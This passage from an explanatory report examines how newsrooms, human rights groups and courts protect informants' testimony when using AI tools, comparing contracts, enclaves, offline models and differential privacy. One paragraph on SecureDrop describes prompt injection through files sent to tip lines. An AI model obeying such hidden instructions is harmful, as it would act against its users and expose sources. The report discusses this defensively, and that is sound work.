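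The professional codes are not binding, though a funder or employer can make one binding on a particular group by writing it into a contract. Under the Murad Code, published in 2022, people who collect accounts of sexual violence in conflict should leave survivors in control of their own information and interview someone only if the interview adds something. The Berkeley Protocol, from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for investigations that use public online material, so it mostly doesn't cover confidential interviews. Its advice to document how investigators handled each item still applies to a transcript that might reach a court, where somebody will ask which program produced the translation. The *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helped write, is also guidance,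 though the ICRC's separate data protection rules bind its own staff.

### What newsrooms have decided

The Associated Press signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2023, but it urges its journalists to keep confidential or sensitive information out of AI tools. In *Should AI Write My Headline?*, Navaroli (2026) thinks reporters should follow that advice even when their newsroom pays for an enterprise account, because only the AI company knows what happens to the text. For public chatbots, she recommends the stricter rule of The Markup, a technology news site, which prohibits staff from entering unpublished drafts. She cites a 2025 Stanford study that found all six large developers it examined appeared to train on users' chats by default.

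A ban on drafts is easier to follow than a ban on "sensitive" material. The reporter with the ministry source may believe a paragraph about a contract awarded without a tender is harmless because it names nobody. If the rule covers every draft, she doesn't have to make that judgment.

Freedom of the Press Foundation judges security by the particular tool and how the journalist uses it, rather than treating all AI as insecure. But its firmest advice is to keep identifying details about sources out of public models, even if the journalist trusts the provider. Besides Confer, it suggests GPT4All or Ollama, which run on the journalist's own device.

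Such rules cover only AI that reporters know they are using. In *Safeguarding Journalism in the AI Era* (2025), the Press Freedom Defense Fund advertised training on finding and switching off AI features in Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Zoom and Adobe products.

Some newsrooms accept hosted models under contract. NRK and Lighthouse Reports did so for the Norwegian verdicts, for reasons that would also be valid elsewhere. Their contract barred storage and training, the question was too large to answer by hand and didn't depend on names, and they had promised nobody anonymity. A newsroom that cites this precedent to process interview notes may have a similar contract, but most of the other reasons don't apply.

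According to Navaroli, the California State University system pays OpenAI $16.9 million under a contract that bars the company from training on the university's data. A newsroom would also need a clause on how long the AI company keeps its data.

### What human rights groups and reporting platforms have decided

HURIDOCS does not switch on every AI feature in every Uwazi database. Ingleton writes that it first asks what its partners need, and that sometimes the right decision is not to use AI. She also warns against depending on proprietary systems, because local groups can lose control of their data. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organizations, also warns in a 2026 study drawing on 293 survey responses from its members that groups adopting AI risk compromising sensitive information and relying too heavily on corporate models, particularly American ones.

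Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) argues that stand-alone generative AI built on unlawful web scraping is incompatible with the right to privacy, and calls for a ban on such systems. Running a model offline doesn't resolve this objection, because it concerns the people whose data was used in training. The models Amnesty examined include DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. A group that accepts Amnesty's argument could still use smaller, specialized models trained on data from a particular field, which the briefing treats more favorably.

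The objection to how Meta trained Llama is serious, but it concerns a duty other than protecting the informant. The stallholder is safer if the group uses Llama on an offline laptop to summarize her interview than if it uses a hosted model. A group that refuses to use either has to find another way to do the hours of work a model would save.

Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, the best-known system for anonymous tips. In its standard setup, journalists open submissions on a computer that never connects to a network, so they can install a local AI model there but can't use a hosted one. The isolation also helps protect against prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a file trick an AI model into doing something its user didn't ask for. Anyone can send such a file to a tip line. Freedom of the Press Foundation considers the danger fairly well contained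 in chatbots that can't act on other systems. It would be greater for an assistant that can read the whole case archive and send email.

A company's internal reporting line usually works differently, because the employer chooses the software and its staff read the reports in an ordinary browser. A rule on who may open her complaint would help the technician more than the choice of model.

### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

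The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it depends on witnesses whom powerful people want to silence. In 2023 its prosecutor, Karim Khan, launched OTPLink, an online platform for submitting evidence, as part of a wider technology upgrade in which Microsoft was a key partner. The ICC said the platform would let communities and governments share information more easily and securely, and would keep a tamper-proof record of how the court had collected and handled that information.

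In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli officials, and he lost access to his Microsoft email. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped serving the court. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his email while the court's other services continued, but a chief prosecutor losing email access is still alarming.

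By October 2025, the International Criminal Court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, made by a German state-owned company, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* attributes the plan to fear of American reprisals. Three court employees later told the Associated Press that the court had switched in 2026, Quell (2026) reported in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*. The court also replaced insurers and financial companies with a presence in the United States.

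The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October 2026. The US Treasury's sanctions office issued several licenses alongside the sanctions, one of which permits certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software (OFAC, 2026). Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, describes the result as a six-month ultimatum. Quell reported that, before the announcement, the Dutch government was already looking for ways to keep paying protected witnesses.

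The court moved mainly because it feared losing its tools, a danger that none of the safeguards examined so far was designed for. A zero-retention contract doesn't help if the provider has to close the account, and a sealed service can also shut a customer out, but a downloaded model keeps working. Human rights groups face the same danger. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian groups over their work with the ICC. A group that sends evidence to The Hague should therefore not keep its only copy of anything on an American service.

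Moving to a European supplier does not remove every American connection. A European office suite replaces email and word processing, but it doesn't transcribe or translate, and staff who miss those features may go back to an American chatbot.

### A child protection report written with ChatGPT

In December 2023, the department responsible for child protection in the Australian state of Victoria reported a privacy incident to the state's information commissioner, OVIC. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) examined the duties under Victorian privacy law to keep personal information accurate and protect it from misuse.

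OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps on both. The worker had given OpenAI, a foreign company, the family's most sensitive details, including the child's name, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*. ChatGPT's text also contained an error that made the child seem safer. According to OVIC, the father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* notes that the court's decision did not change as a result.

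None of the privacy safeguards would have caught the error about the doll. A model on the department's own server or inside an enclave could have made the same mistake. Only a person who knew the case and compared the draft with the notes could have noticed it.

OVIC held the department responsible, not only the worker who used ChatGPT. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *GenAI in the workplace* describes the findings as the first by an Australian privacy commissioner on an employee's use of generative AI at work. The department had no specific rule against what the worker did. Nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. An internal review of one year of cases from the worker's unit found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them.

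OVIC ordered the department to forbid such tools and to block ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and others for two years. This was a reasonable emergency measure, since the department had just sent an abused child's file to a chatbot. But a block works only on computers that the department manages, so an overworked employee could still use these tools on a personal phone.

### The safeguards compared

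The table shows how well each of the four safeguards protects against the threats described in the earlier cases. "Contract" means zero retention with a ban on training, and "protected hardware" means a sealed service such as Confer.

| Threat | Contract | Protected hardware | On-premise | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored logs | Good, except for flagged text, uploaded files and outside tools | Good for the text; some metadata remains | No provider log, but the organization makes its own copies | No help |
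| Legal demands | The provider has little to hand over | The provider can't read what it holds | The demand goes to the organization | No help |
| Memorization | Good | Good if the service stores nothing | Good unless the organization fine-tunes a model | Good at a small ε per person, but the model gets worse |
| Re-identification | No help once the text is public | No help once the text is public | No help once the text is public | Good for counts, useless for a single interview |
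| Device seizure | Depends on what the device stores or can open | Depends on what the device stores or can open | Worst, because the archive is on the machine | No help |

Contracts and protected hardware look alike in the first row but fail differently. A contract fails if the provider breaks it or the customer uses a feature it doesn't cover. Protected hardware fails if the enclave's software is flawed or someone tampers with the chip. Both options are acceptable for an organization that mainly fears subpoenas and careless storage, but not for one that fears an intelligence service with access to the data center.

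With on-premise processing, legal demands go to the organization itself. This is an advantage for a newspaper with lawyers and independent courts, because it can claim reporter's privilege. A human rights group in a country where soldiers shoot people at checkpoints would much rather the state had to ask a foreign company that holds none of the group's data.

The differential privacy column is almost empty because most of the threats concern one person's words. The method is still useful for publishing counts and for limiting what a fine-tuned model can reveal.

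The re-identification row matters most for anything the organization publishes about one person, where only editing helps.

### A worked example: 400 interviews in a small language

Suppose an NGO has recorded 400 witness interviews of about forty minutes each, in a language with little text online. The state is the likely adversary. The NGO's office is inside the country, and its staff includes one part-time technician and two people who speak the language. A partner organization abroad will help. The NGO has to transcribe, translate, search and publish the interviews.

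Without AI, transcribing the roughly 267 hours of recordings would take one person 800 to 1,070 hours, or 20 to 27 weeks. At 6,000 words an interview, the transcripts would total 2.4 million words. A translator working at 2,500 words a day would need 960 working days, or about four years.

The NGO should transcribe with an open-weight speech model on an offline laptop, since the voices are the most identifying data it holds. Speech models do badly in many such languages, so the staff should first test the model on a few invented interviews, then divide the real ones between typing by hand and machine transcription. If the interviewers' notes mark 60 interviews as central, one person can type up their 40 hours of audio in three or four weeks. Staff would use the machine transcripts of the other 340 only to find passages, and would listen to the recording before relying on any of them.

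The choice would change if the local model produced nonsense and a hosted one did well on the same invented recordings. The NGO could then send the least dangerous interviews to a sealed service, if it found one that accepts audio, and keep the rest for human typists. If the office expected a raid, the NGO should instead send the encrypted recordings to the partner abroad, which should run the model.

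A local model can produce draft translations that show which interviews matter. A bilingual person then has to check every passage that the NGO quotes or draws a conclusion from, particularly names, negations and who did what to whom. HURIDOCS's encouraging scores for local translation were for major languages, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would translate the language of these interviews. If the drafts are unusable, the NGO could hire translators, but in a small language community a translator may recognize the witness or be related to the man she accuses. A hosted model under a zero-retention contract could then be the safer choice for interviews about, for example, evictions by a private company with no influence over the provider. For killings by soldiers, vetted translators who live abroad would be better.

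For search, the NGO should connect an unmodified local model to a separate index for each investigation, stored on an encrypted disk. Each index should include both the original text and the translation, because the model may process the original language poorly. The NGO shouldn't fine-tune a model on the interviews. With only four hundred of them, the model could memorize much of their text, and the index already makes them searchable. If colleagues in several countries need access, a server at the partner's office is probably worth the added risk of a network connection, as long as each person can open only the cases they work on.

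Publishing takes the most human time. For each quotation, an editor should write down who could still fit the description and which records could narrow it further, as with the four stallholders at the checkpoint. A local model can then try to guess from the draft who is speaking. A correct guess is a clear warning, but a failed one proves little, because the model doesn't have the clinic's or the phone company's records. The NGO can publish totals with differential privacy at an ε of about 1 per person, using areas large enough that an error of two or three doesn't matter. It can confidentially give a court the exact dates and places the court needs, and leave them out of the report.

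Some survivors want their names in the report, and that would change this last choice more than any technology could. The NGO should make sure a witness who wants to be named understands that she can't withdraw her name after publication, and check that naming her doesn't also identify her neighbors.

In this plan, the commercial hosted model receives very little testimony. It can still answer general questions or help the technician repair the search software, through an account that never receives interviews.

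### What refusing AI costs

An organization can avoid all these risks by not processing testimony with AI. It should consider this option first when it has only a small amount of testimony, since typing up the twenty interviews about the checkpoint shooting, for example, is less work than setting up a server.

When a group has 400 interviews to process, refusing to use AI also harms people. A witness who risked her safety to describe a killing gains nothing if no one listens to her recording for four years. In that time, the group may overlook a second witness who saw the same soldiers, or miss a court's deadline. The recordings can also be seized at any point during those years, so the delay prolongs the exposure it was meant to prevent.

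Refusing to use AI may also fail to keep testimony out of it. The Victorian figures show how many people will try a useful tool before their employer has decided anything, though they come from a single department, and opening a website isn't the same as pasting a case file into it. If an organization bans AI and offers no substitute, some of the testimony will probably end up in personal accounts, which have the weakest terms. The organization can't inspect those accounts, so it won't know to warn the informant.

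A modest local tool that staff use may therefore protect informants better than a strict ban. Employers could misuse this argument to justify almost any deployment. It supports giving investigators an approved way to transcribe interviews, but not sending testimony to the most convenient provider just because somebody might do so anyway.

### What an informant should hear before she agrees

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it. The ICRC's handbook warns that people in desperate situations may not be free to refuse, so a signature is weak evidence that they agreed. The stallholder may believe that the group will help her only if she accepts everything. The investigator should tell her that she can refuse AI and still give her testimony, and should have someone available to type it so that she can in fact refuse.

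An informant needs to know who will receive her words and what could go wrong, but she doesn't need to learn terms like "token" or "enclave". For an offline model, the investigator might explain that a program on the group's own computer will write down the interview, that no company will receive it, and that anyone who seized the unlocked computer could read it. For a hosted model, the investigator would have to explain that a company in another country will process her words, that it has promised not to keep them except in certain cases, and that a court there could demand whatever it still has.

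The investigator should also cover:

- how long the group will keep the recording, and who can open it
- which details the report will include, and that people who know her might recognize her even without her name
- what the group can delete if she changes her mind, and what it can't, such as a published report or a model already trained on her interview
- how the group will reach her safely if someone demands or steals her testimony, or whether it won't be able to.

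The investigator should not promise anonymity, because redaction failed to hide some of the speakers in the Anthropic interviews. The investigator can keep a less comforting promise: "We will remove your name and change what we can, but we can't be certain."

Consent is harder to settle for older interviews. Witnesses who spoke in 2019 agreed to a recorder and perhaps a translator, but nobody mentioned AI. Asking them again could expose them, since a call from a human rights group is evidence that they talked. Transcribing the old recordings offline is close enough to what they accepted, because it gives nobody else access to their words. Sending the recordings to an AI provider adds a recipient they weren't told about, so the group shouldn't do it unless it can safely ask for their consent.

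The group also still has a duty of care after the witness consents. The investigator should ask her which neighbor would recognize her story, since she knows that better than anyone, but she can't judge whether a provider's exceptions for flagged text are acceptable or whether an attestation check works. The group shouldn't ask her to approve a tool that it wouldn't consider safe for her interview.
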